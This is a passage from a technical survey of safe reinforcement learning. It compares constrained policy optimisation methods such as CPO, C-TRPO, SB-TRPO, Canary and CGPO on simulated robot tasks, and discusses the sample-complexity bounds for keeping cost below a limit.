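Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the simplest robot, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

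The three robots were a point mass with 2 action dimensions, a four-legged ant with 8 and a humanoid with 10. All three trained on Circle, but only the point mass and the ant trained on Gather. The limits on Circle were 5 or 10. Those on Gather were much stricter, at 0.1 for the point mass (about one bomb every ten episodes) and 0.2 for the ant.

The main comparison was with primal-dual optimization, a form of the Lagrangian method. Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust-region updates, so the difference lay in how each method set the price on cost. The primal-dual method adjusted its price gradually:

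$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \nu_k + 0.01\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr).$$

When the cost is 10 above the limit, one update of the primal-dual method raises the Lagrange multiplier by only 0.1. On Circle, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five combinations of robot and task, without earning less reward than the primal-dual method.

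The comparison used the shaped cost $C^+$ for every task except the point robot on Gather, where episodes lasted only 15 steps and there was no cost shaping. The results with $C^+$ show how well each method controlled the quantity it was constraining, not how often the robots were unsafe. In a separate test that measured the original cost, shaping generally improved compliance and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, but CPO came close to the limit even without shaping.

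Another test used TRPO with a fixed penalty in place of the constraint, at weights of 1, 5 and 50. For the ant on Circle, agents trained with a weight of 1 pursued reward and incurred very high constraint costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. This is good evidence that a fixed penalty can be hard to tune, though three weights on a few tasks do not rule out a workable value between 1 and 5.

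CPO did worse in the original Safety Gym comparison, where it exceeded the limit on almost all tasks. That comparison left out the learned failure predictor, so CPO ran without its safety margin. The tasks were also probably harder than those of 2017.

### Why the cost oscillates around the limit

CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint, which affects the update only when the policy is already close to the limit.

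In the two-weight example, policies with costs of 10 and 23 take the same step if their gradients are the same, because the limit has no effect until a step would cross it. CPO therefore doesn't take smaller steps as the policy approaches the limit. Once there, it aims for a predicted cost of exactly 25, which leaves no room for error. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about half of these updates will end above the limit. Underestimating the current cost can also stop CPO from applying the limit. If the true cost is 24.4 but the batch gives an estimate of 23, CPO takes the unrestricted step and the cost rises to 25.2.

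Once the policy is back under the limit, CPO immediately returns to raising the reward, and the cycle can start again. Milosevic and colleagues tested a remedy called hysteresis, in which recovery after a violation continues until the cost has fallen below 80% of the limit. This made CPO safer across their eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their own algorithm, C-TRPO, builds the cost limit into the shape of the trust region. Even without hysteresis, it had a lower cost regret than CPO had with it, so stopping recovery too early is only part of CPO's problem.

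A stricter limit also provides a margin, but it can greatly reduce reward. *AutoCost* (2023) tested limits below zero, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative. With a limit of −0.1, CPO had almost no violations, and with −1 it had none, but its reward dropped sharply because its updates were based only on the cost.

A limit of zero can have a similar effect. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient on a task where a car drives in a circle. Most angles were around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little to raise the reward or even lowered it. They concluded that CPO was in recovery for much of its training.

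Recovery can also lead to a policy that is safe but earns less reward than it could. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example that works like a room. The agent gets a reward for entering and, once inside, can take a safe action or a dangerous one. The best policy always enters and then acts safely. But as long as the policy has any chance of taking the dangerous action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO with a cost limit of zero never increases the probability of entering. A policy that enters half the time at the start of training can therefore never earn more than half the best possible reward.

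## Later trust-region methods and what they change

Most successors to CPO keep its outline but change how they compute the step, which policies count as nearby, how much the cost must fall, or which property of the cost they constrain.

### Computing the step differently

In each update, Projection-based CPO (PCPO, 2020) first takes the ordinary TRPO step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the surrogate cost constraint. In the two-weight example used for CPO, when the current cost is 24.4, the reward step is (0.06, 0.08) and the projection changes it to (0.06, 0.06). The predicted cost is 25, as with CPO, but the predicted gain in reward is 0.42 instead of CPO's 0.48, because the projection ignores reward.

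First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS, 2020) solves almost the same problem as CPO, but over all possible policies instead of network weights. It then projects the solution back by fitting the network to it, which requires only gradients and avoids CPO's computationally demanding curvature matrix $H$. Constrained Update Projection (CUP, 2022) also has a projection stage, and builds its surrogates from a more general family of performance bounds.

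A more recent method removes the need for a separate recovery step. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the constraint into a penalty on the predicted excess:

$$\max_{\pi}\; L(\pi) - \sigma\max\bigl(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)+L_C(\pi)-d\bigr)\quad\text{within the trust region.}$$

This problem always has a solution. The penalty is also exact, meaning that the solution is the same as with the hard constraint if $\sigma$ is at least as large as $\nu$, CPO's multiplier on the cost constraint. In the two-weight example, $\nu$ is 0.175 at a cost of 24.4 and 0.625 at 25.6, so $\sigma = 1$ gives CPO's step in both cases. At a cost of 28, where CPO switches to recovery, the penalised problem gives the step (0.045, −0.089). This step has a predicted cost of 27.1 and a predicted loss of reward of 0.22, compared with 27.0 and 0.40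 for CPO's recovery step. As $\sigma$ grows, the penalised step approaches the recovery step.

Sun and colleagues prove that if every update also allows for the worst-case prediction error, the excess cost never increases from one update to the next, whatever the initial policy. As with CPO, such updates are too small to be useful. The practical algorithm, FCPO, therefore drops the error terms and borrows from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a relative of TRPO that discourages large changes in the probability of any sampled action. FCPO stops updating on a batch once the KL divergence exceeds its limit. With a KL limit in place of the error terms, the worst-case bound again contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

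The final evaluation compared FCPO with four other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25. FCPO earned the highest reward on all eight tasks and met the limit on six, whereas CPO met it on four. The largest gap in reward was on a swimming task, where FCPO earned 147 and CPO 39. FCPO exceeded the limit on the two tasks where a robot drives to goals among hazards, and its average costs there, 29.8 and 31.4, were the highest of the five methods. The evaluated policies came from a single training seed, so the results give little evidence of how reliably training succeeds. On one task, the figures for CPO and for P3O, a penalty method based on PPO, are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

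Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also avoid forcing an unsafe policy back within the limit in one update. They first solve a problem that doesn't involve a neural network and whose solution is guaranteed to move towards the safe policy set, then train the network to imitate that solution. They prove that this class of methods converges to the safe policy set, and report more stable training early on, before the policy has learned where the constraints lie. The imitation stage may introduce error if the network copies the solution imperfectly.

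### A trust region with a barrier

CPO's trust region has the same shape whether the current policy is far below the cost limit or just under it. Milosevic and colleagues change the shape. Their algorithm, Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), adds a term to the KL divergence that grows as the new policy's cost approaches the limit. Let $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the current policy's margin below the limit and $m' = d - J_C(\pi')$ the new policy's. The new divergence is

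$$D_C = \bar D_{KL} + w\,\bigl[\phi(m)-\phi(m')-\phi'(m')(m-m')\bigr],$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence and $w$ sets the strength of the barrier. The function $\phi$ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as the margin approaches zero. For $\phi(x)=x\log x$, the choice in their experiments, the bracket is

$$m\log\frac{m}{m'}-m+m'.$$

If the current margin is 10, this is 1.9 for a new margin of 5, 14 for a margin of 1 and 36 for a margin of 0.1. It grows without limit as the new margin approaches zero, so any policy with $D_C \le \delta$ has a positive margin. The exact trust region therefore contains only safe policies, however large $\delta$ is.

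The exact region is impossible to compute because $m'$ depends on the new policy's true cost, which is unknown until that policy has run. C-TRPO uses the predicted cost instead, so its actual region contains only policies that the surrogate predicts to be safe. The prediction can be wrong for the same reasons as in CPO.

The computable version also swaps the two policies in the barrier term. With $\phi(x)=x\log x$, the bracket then stays finite and equals $m$ when the predicted margin reaches zero. An update from a policy whose margin is small compared with $\delta/w$ can therefore reach the predicted limit. A logarithmic barrier, $\phi(x)=-\log x$, would avoid this, but Milosevic and colleagues found that $x\log x$ performed better.

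In the practical algorithm, the barrier changes CPO's matrix $H$ to $H + \frac{w}{m}\,b\,b^\top$, where $b$ is the cost gradient. This flattens the ellipsoid in the direction that changes the cost, and the effect gets stronger as the margin shrinks. The two-weight example shows the difference, with $w=1$ and a limit of 25:

| Current cost | CPO step | Predicted cost | C-TRPO step | Predicted cost |
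|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.06, 0.08) | 10.8 | (0.090, 0.016) | 10.16 |
| 23 | (0.06, 0.08) | 23.8 | (0.098, 0.003) | 23.03 |
| 24.4 | (0.08, 0.06) | 25 | (0.099, 0.001) | 24.41 |

Unlike CPO, C-TRPO turns before it reaches the cost limit and then moves almost parallel to it. This sacrifices some immediate reward. At a cost of 24.4, the predicted reward gain is 0.30 instead of 0.48. These numbers depend on the units of cost, because multiplying all costs by 100 makes C-TRPO's barrier 100 times stronger.

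Units also make the theoretical improvement over CPO look larger than it is. Milosevic and colleagues multiply all returns and costs by $1-\gamma$, so a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total cost of 1, instead of the unscaled 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Their worst-case bound therefore contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ where CPO's contains its square. The actual improvement comes from the barrier term, which uses up part of the limit $\delta$. This leaves less for the KL divergence, so the possible prediction error is somewhat smaller. As $w$ approaches zero, the update and its bound become those of CPO.

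They also prove a stronger result for an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps with exact gradients. If the initial policy is safe and the policy class is rich enough, training never leaves the set of safe policies and converges to the best reward in that set. With a fixed barrier penalty in the objective, training would settle some distance from the best safe policy. For real updates, the result means only that violations should disappear as the steps get smaller and the estimates more accurate.

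When the policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps with the ordinary KL divergence. It uses the same 80% hysteresis rule that made CPO safer. Without this rule, training that started with an unsafe policy can get stuck just under the limit, where the barrier is strongest. The rule slightly lowers C-TRPO's reward.

### What the barrier achieves in practice

Milosevic and colleagues included C-TRPO in their ten-algorithm comparison, which covered four tasks with a speed limit and four with navigation hazards. Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO finished under the cost limit, while CPO and CUP did not, and its reward was competitive with the best. Its cost regret was much lower than that of the other high-reward methods and similar to PCPO's. Two of the tasks show how much the averages hide:

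| Method | Ant speed limit: reward | Final cost | Cost regret | Point Goal: reward | Final cost | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 |
| PCPO | 1,710 | 17.7 | 251 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 2,674 |
| FOCOPS | 2,942 | 28.1 | 2,258 | 17.6 | 33.7 | 5,918 |
| CUP | 3,092 | 25.1 | 3,161 | 22.4 | 45.2 | 11,716 |
| P3O | 3,123 | 21.2 | 11 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 1,215 |
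| C-TRPO | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |

On the ant task, C-TRPO's cost regret was more than 80% lower than CPO's, with almost no loss of reward. On Point Goal, where a point robot drives to goals among hazards, C-TRPO was barely better than CPO, and both methods' final costs were above the customary limit of 25. C-TRPO's final cost exceeded 25 on three of the four navigation tasks, and on one of them its cost regret was slightly higher than CPO's. Most of its advantage over CPO came from three of the speed-limit tasks.

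P3O matched C-TRPO's reward on the ant task with far less cost regret, but achieved only about a quarter of C-TRPO's reward on Point Goal. Rankings based on benchmark averages therefore depend heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

One plausible reason for the difference is the quality of the cost signal. A robot's speed at each step shows how close it is to breaking a speed limit, whereas contact with a hazard is rarer and comes without warning. Milosevic and colleagues confirmed that the barrier depends on good cost estimates. When they added noise to the cost value function on the ant task, cost regret rose with the amount of noise. Reward also started to fall when they raised $w$ above 1, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence.

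*Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes sTRPO, which also reshapes the region, by learning which behaviour to avoid. It trains a second, deliberately unsafe policy and reduces the main policy's overlap with it at each update. The unsafe policy can train in a simulator, so its accidents need not happen on the real robot. On Safety Gymnasium, sTRPO had significantly fewer violations than seven other methods, with competitive reward. Its protection presumably depends on whether the unsafe policy finds all the important dangers, and in a simulator it can find only those the designers included.

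### Demanding only part of the possible cost reduction

C-TRPO's barrier needs a positive margin. With a cost limit of zero and costs that are never negative, no policy has one, so C-TRPO can do little except recover. CPO has much the same problem. Wagner and colleagues designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) for this case. At every update it looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies

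$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\bigr),$$

where $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. The safety bias $\beta$ is the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that the update must achieve. At $\beta=1$ the cost must fall as far as it can, which reproduces CPO with a zero limit, including its recovery step. At $\beta=0.75$ a quarter of the possible reduction is optional, and the update can use that freedom to pursue reward.

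This solves the problem in the room example, where CPO with a zero limit never makes the agent more likely to enter the room and collect its reward. Suppose the agent enters half the time and, once inside, chooses the dangerous action half the time. The largest cost reduction comes from making both entering and the dangerous action less likely. But for small steps with $\gamma$ close to 1, a step that only reduces the dangerous action achieves about 82% of that reduction. This exceeds the 75% required with $\beta=0.75$, so the update can make entering slightly more likely. As the probability of the dangerous action approaches zero, entering becomes harmless and the policy can reach the full reward.

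Wagner and colleagues prove that in any finite problem the ideal update converges to the lowest possible cost for every $\beta$ above 0. For $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, it also reaches the highest reward among the policies with that cost.

The practical algorithm computes two full trust-region steps, $\Delta_r$ for the largest gain in reward and $\Delta_c$ for the largest reduction in cost, and mixes them:

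$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c.$$

The method uses the smallest $\mu$ for which the predicted cost reduction is at least $\beta$ times that of $\Delta_c$. Because both steps lie within the ellipsoid, so does every mixture of them. In the two-weight example, $\Delta_r=(0.06, 0.08)$ and $\Delta_c=(0,-0.1)$, and $\Delta_c$ lowers the predicted cost by 1. With $\beta=0.75$, $\mu$ is 0.86 and the step is about (0.008, −0.075). This step lowers the predicted cost by 0.75 and the predicted reward by 0.28, compared with a predicted reward loss of 0.40 for pure recovery.

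The point (0.066, −0.075) is a better step than the mixture. It is also inside the trust region and lowers the cost just as much, but loses only 0.10 of reward. Wagner and colleagues derive a formula for the best step but avoid it because it is numerically fragile for large networks. They prove that a sufficiently small step along the mixture lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. Such a step also raises the reward if the cost-reducing step doesn't conflict with the reward gradient. In the two-weight example they conflict, so the reward falls.

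### Results with a cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO with $\beta=0.75$ against ten existing methods on the hardest versions of the navigation tasks and on two speed-limit tasks, with five seeds per method. In Car Circle, a car earns reward for driving in a circle but has to stay inside a boundary.

| Method | Car Circle: reward | Episodes without violation | Average cost | Point Goal: reward | Episodes without violation | Average cost |
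|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 0.28 | 2.4 | 68% | 18 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | 0.98 | −1.5 | 86% | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 97% | 3.9 | −2.5 | 88% | 8.7 |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 96% | 3.9 | 6.5 | 34% | 88 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times the reward. Videos show that the cars trained with CPO and C-TRPO mostly moved back and forth near the centre, where they rarely violated the constraint but made little progress. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO's advantage was less clear. It learned to reach some goals, but it violated the constraint in about a third of episodes, more than twice as often as CPO.

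C-TRPO performs well with a limit of 25 but poorly here because the limit is zero. With a positive limit, it spends much of its training below that limit, where the barrier guides its updates while it improves the reward. With a zero limit, it spends much of its training in recovery, where the barrier has no effect. Wagner and colleagues found that the updates of both C-TRPO and CPO were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed against it, whereas SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to it.

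With its cost limit raised to 15, C-TRPO did nearly as well as SB-TRPO on Point Goal. C-TRPO completed 66% of episodes without a violation, and its average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero, was 1.2, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO. On Car Circle, the same change increased C-TRPO's reward by this measure to 11 but reduced its violation-free episodes to 69%. A positive limit can therefore be a workable substitute for a zero limit on some tasks, but the right value varies by task. SB-TRPO cannot aim for an arbitrary positive limit because it always pushes the cost down.

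The comparison gives SB-TRPO one advantage, because Wagner and colleagues chose its $\beta$ after a small search between 0.6 and 0.9, while the other methods kept their library's default settings. Within that range, raising $\beta$ increased safety and reduced reward along a nearly straight line, and most other methods fell below that line. The result also depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages. The main version uses observed returns instead of a critic (a learned function that predicts future reward or cost), which made its updates about 30 times faster. With critics and the same $\beta$, reward on Point Goal roughly tripled, but only 51% of episodes were free of violations. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 brought both figures back close to those of the main version.

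The highest violation-free rate that any method achieved on any of the four hardest tasks, in which the robots push boxes or drive to goals, was 93%, by CPO with a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all these methods, and recommend additional safeguards when a trained policy is in use. They also found that SB-TRPO sometimes became unsafe again on Car Circle after its cost had been close to zero. Once the policy is safe, SB-TRPO's update includes no measure of how close the policy is to becoming unsafe, which C-TRPO's barrier provides when the limit is positive.

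### Limiting the tail instead of the average

All these methods constrain the expected cost, so a few disastrous episodes can hide among many good ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* instead limits the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds the limit:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\varepsilon.$$

CPO can handle this constraint directly if each episode has a cost of 1 when its original total cost exceeds $d$ and 0 otherwise. But with $\varepsilon=0.02$, a batch of 100 episodes from a policy at the threshold contains only about two with a cost of 1, so the cost gradient depends on those two episodes. Conditional value-at-risk, a common alternative, limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, so it has the same difficulty.

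The new method, Canary, uses the mean and variance of the cost, which it can estimate from the whole batch. Cantelli's inequality says that a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ exceeds its mean by $x$ or more with probability at most $s^2/(s^2+x^2)$. Setting $x=d-\mu$ and requiring this bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mu+s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\;\le\;d.$$

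For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The condition is stricter because the guarantee must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

To use CPO's surrogates, Canary has to express the variance as a sum of costs per step. Without discounting, if the agent has accumulated a cost of $y$ and the next step costs $c$, the squared total grows by $c^2+2yc$. Canary treats this increase as a second cost and adds $y$ to the state, as Sootla and colleagues did with the remaining budget. It then takes a CPO-like step with constraints on both the mean and the tail. If no policy in the trust region is predicted to bring the mean within the limit, it lowers the mean cost first. If it can meet the mean constraint but not the tail constraint,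 it moves towards the tail constraint while keeping the predicted mean within the limit.

The paper tests Canary on three tasks with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 30 seeds each: an ant with a battery budget, a version of Point Goal and a small grid of icy tiles. A run counts as reliable if its average violation probability in the second half of training is at most 2%.

| Method | Reliable runs: ant | Point Goal | Icy grid | Reward: ant | Point Goal | Icy grid |
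|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| CPO with a 0-or-1 cost | 0% | 0% | 7% | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| CPO with conditional value-at-risk | 0% | 87% | 53% | 123 | 6.4 | 0.93 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, but it earned less than half of CPO's reward on the ant and Point Goal tasks. On Point Goal, the conditional value-at-risk method was equally reliable and had a higher average reward, though the rewards varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

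Canary did not satisfy its own constraint on the ant and Point Goal tasks, where the mean and variance violated the Cantelli condition in every run. Most runs still kept violations below 2%, but only because the condition is much stricter than necessary. A normal approximation could not have replaced it, because it would have underestimated the violation probability on the ant task by a factor of about two million.

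Canary also helps less when accidents are rare, because the relative error of its estimates depends on how many episodes have nonzero cost. Battery drain, for example, occurs in every episode, so every episode helps to estimate its mean and variance. If only one episode in 50 contains a collision and the rest have zero cost, Canary has as few informative episodes as the methods it was designed to improve on.

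## The samples needed to know what a policy costs

To keep a policy's cost under a limit, an algorithm has to estimate that cost from a finite batch of episodes. This is a problem for every constrained update, and rare collisions are an extreme case. On-policy methods discard each batch after one update, and small trust regions mean they need many updates.

Unconstrained methods such as TRPO also rely on estimates from samples, but noise does less harm there because later updates can make up for one wasted on a poor reward estimate. In constrained methods, a poor cost estimate near the limit can produce an unsafe policy, which then collects the next batch. Costs are also often harder to measure than rewards because they are rarer.

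### What 20 episodes can show

Safety Gymnasium episodes usually last 1,000 steps, so the 20,000 steps that Wagner and colleagues gathered for each update amount to 20 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the batch average is $30/\sqrt{20} \approx 6.7$, more than a quarter of the usual limit of 25. A policy with a true average cost of 30 would produce a batch average below 25 about 23% of the time, and CPO would treat it as safe. For 95% confidence that the true cost is under 25, the batch average would have to be below about 14.

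The standard error falls only with the square root of the batch size. Reducing it to 1 takes 900 episodes, or 900,000 steps, per update. A run of 10 million steps would then allow 11 updates instead of 500.

Rare violations are even harder to measure. If each episode has a violation with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of 20 clean episodes is $(1-p)^{20}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 14%, so at 95% confidence, 20 clean episodes are consistent with a true violation rate as high as 14%. For $n$ clean episodes, the upper bound on the rate is roughly $3/n$. Certifying a rate of at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 episodes if all are clean, or about 4,700 if one has a violation.

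Such a certificate covers one fixed policy, so it does not apply after the next update. Testing each of 1,000 successive policies this thoroughly would take 3 billion steps.

### Critics that underestimate the cost

More episodes reduce random noise but not systematic error. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics have such an error and tend to predict too little cost.

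When a policy is over the cost limit, the update favours actions with a low estimated cost. Some of these estimates are low only because the critic's error happens to be negative. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9, although each estimate is right on average. If the critic then uses such minima as training targets for earlier states, the error spreads to those states.

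This argument fits Q-learning, where the critic itself takes the minimum over actions. It applies less directly to CPO, whose critic only estimates the cost of the current policy. But Gao and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions in CPO and in Stooke and colleagues' PID Lagrangian method with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that the predictions were consistently too low. This bias could also arise if the critic lags behind while the agent learns to move faster and incurs more cost.

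Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to any state $s$ that resembles them:

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2 + 0.001}},$$

where $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{10}$ are the distances to the ten most similar states in memory. A stored state identical to $s$ adds 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. MICE normalises this cost and gives it a weight that rises when the critic predicts less cost than the agent actually incurs and falls when it predicts more. The trust region keeps the new policy close to the one that filled the memory, so the stored states stay relevant.

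Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks with a speed limit, using six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE had far fewer violations than the PID Lagrangian method and CUP, with similar or better reward, and its critic's bias was close to zero. On the speed-limit tasks, MICE's cost stayed under the limit throughout training. When they instead added a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate, the reward fell, and the constant 5 led to more violations than 3. This suggests that where the extra cost is added matters, and that general caution does not explain MICE's results.

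The memory is empty until the agent has had accidents, so MICE cannot prevent the first ones. Where accidents are too damaging, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data. The weight also depends on sampled costs, which brings back some of the noise of small batches. In theory, MICE lowers CPO's worst-case bound by the expected total of the added costs, but the much larger term with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ remains.

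### Discounted estimates of undiscounted limits

A second systematic error arises because safety benchmarks usually limit the plain sum of costs over a fixed-length episode, whereas CPO's surrogate predicts a discounted sum over an infinite future. Suppose an update adds ten unsafe steps, starting at step 500. The episode's cost rises by 10, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost rises by only about 0.06. Implementations often reduce this error by weighting all sampled states equally, but their advantages still discount costs that lie far ahead.

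*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* reports that the usual estimate of the change in cost was off by more than the change itself (a relative error above 1), even in a simple task where the cost depends only on the agent's position along a line.

The paper's alternative, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), needs a simulator whose physics is differentiable, so that software can calculate how a small change in an action alters every later state. From this, CGPO computes the gradient of the undiscounted cost with respect to the network's weights and predicts

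$$J_C(\theta+\Delta) \approx J_C(\theta) + \Delta^\top \nabla J_C(\theta).$$

The error is at most proportional to $\|\Delta\|^2$, so CGPO limits how far the weights move. It shrinks this trust region when its predictions are inaccurate, and it allows less error when the policy's cost is close to the limit.

The experiments used five seeds and four simulated robots with limits on position or speed. The table shows the number of environment steps to convergence and the share of updates near the limit that ended in a violation. SHAC-Lag is a Lagrangian method that also uses the simulator's gradients.

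| Task | CPO: steps | Violations | SHAC-Lag: steps | Violations | CGPO: steps | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6.7 million | 6% | 2.3 million | 46% | 1.8 million | 4% |
| Reacher | 2.0 million | 31% | 3.0 million | 51% | 1.2 million | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | 5.8 million | – | 3.2 million | 66% | 2.0 million | 7% |
| Ant | 16.9 million | 25% | 16.7 million | 58% | 8.5 million | 6% |

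(CPO has no violation figure for HalfCheetah because it did not find the best feasible policy and made no updates near the limit.)

CGPO was the fastest and safest of the three on every task. Some of its speed probably comes from the simulator's gradients, since SHAC-Lag, which also uses them, needed far fewer steps than CPO on CartPole and HalfCheetah. But the gradients alone did not make SHAC-Lag safe. CGPO's estimates were less accurate on HalfCheetah, where the physics is less smooth. If the dynamics are not differentiable, CGPO can take its gradients from a learned model of the environment. This worked on two test tasks but required more computation.

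Agnihotri addresses the same mismatch with a version of the performance-difference identity for fixed-length episodes, and builds a policy-optimisation algorithm, e-COP, on it.

### The price of strict safety

Even with unbiased estimates, no algorithm can guarantee a good, safe policy without a minimum number of samples. The sharpest results are for small problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where an algorithm can estimate the outcome of every action in every state separately.

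Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The aim is to find, with high probability, a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the cost limit allows. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

| Requirement on the final policy | Samples |
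|---|---|
| Cost at most $d + \varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Cost at most $d$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$ |

The first rate is the same as for a problem without a constraint. The second is higher, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the limit. If the safest policy has a cost of 15 and the limit is 25, $\zeta$ is 10.

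The higher rate comes from the safety margin. An algorithm with imperfect cost estimates can only guarantee a cost of at most $d$ by aiming for a stricter limit, $d - \Delta$. It can meet that limit by following the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. Following the safest policy may lower an episode's return by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the margin can lower the average return by $\Delta/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ must be no larger than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$.

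The cost estimates must be at least that accurate, or the margin will not cover their error. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ in the first rate gives the second.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\zeta = 10$, the return may be off by 1, but the cost estimate has to be accurate to about 0.1. Strict safety then takes 100 times as many samples. The factor rises to 10,000 at $\zeta = 1$, and at the maximum of $\zeta = 100$ strict safety needs no extra samples. If the cost limit is zero and costs are never negative, $\zeta$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

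A real robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state, but this restriction does not change the rates. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves corresponding results for an agent that learns from ordinary episodes of $H$ steps. The agent needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations are acceptable and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if they are not. For 100 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = \zeta = 10$, these formulas give 4 million and 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neural networks can need far fewer episodes when experience in one state carries over to similar ones, but then these guarantees no longer apply.

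The distinction also holds in other settings. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the analysis to several limits at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers problems with a limit on the average cost per step. It also tightens the constraint to obtain strict safety, and the rate again contains $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

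### Staying safe throughout learning

All these rates are for the policy the algorithm returns at the end. Liu and colleagues' algorithm may exceed the limit in individual episodes, and their measure of total violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, require every policy during training to meet the limit, with high probability. Their method maximises

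$$J(\pi) + \eta\,\log\bigl(d - J_C(\pi)\bigr),$$

where the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The algorithm starts from a policy already known to be safe. It also chooses each step size from confidence bounds on the cost and its gradient, so that an update is unlikely to cross the limit.

The gradient of the logarithm contains $1/(d - J_C)$, so it is more sensitive to errors in the cost estimate when the margin $d - J_C$ is small. An error of 0.5 changes this factor by about 5% if the margin is 10, but can double it if the margin is 1. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin takes 16 times as many episodes.

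Ni and Kamgarpour show that the barrier keeps the margin at least proportional to $\eta$. To get within about $\varepsilon$ of the best return, $\eta$ itself has to be about $\varepsilon$. Each update then needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes and training needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-6}$. They compare this with other policy-gradient methods:

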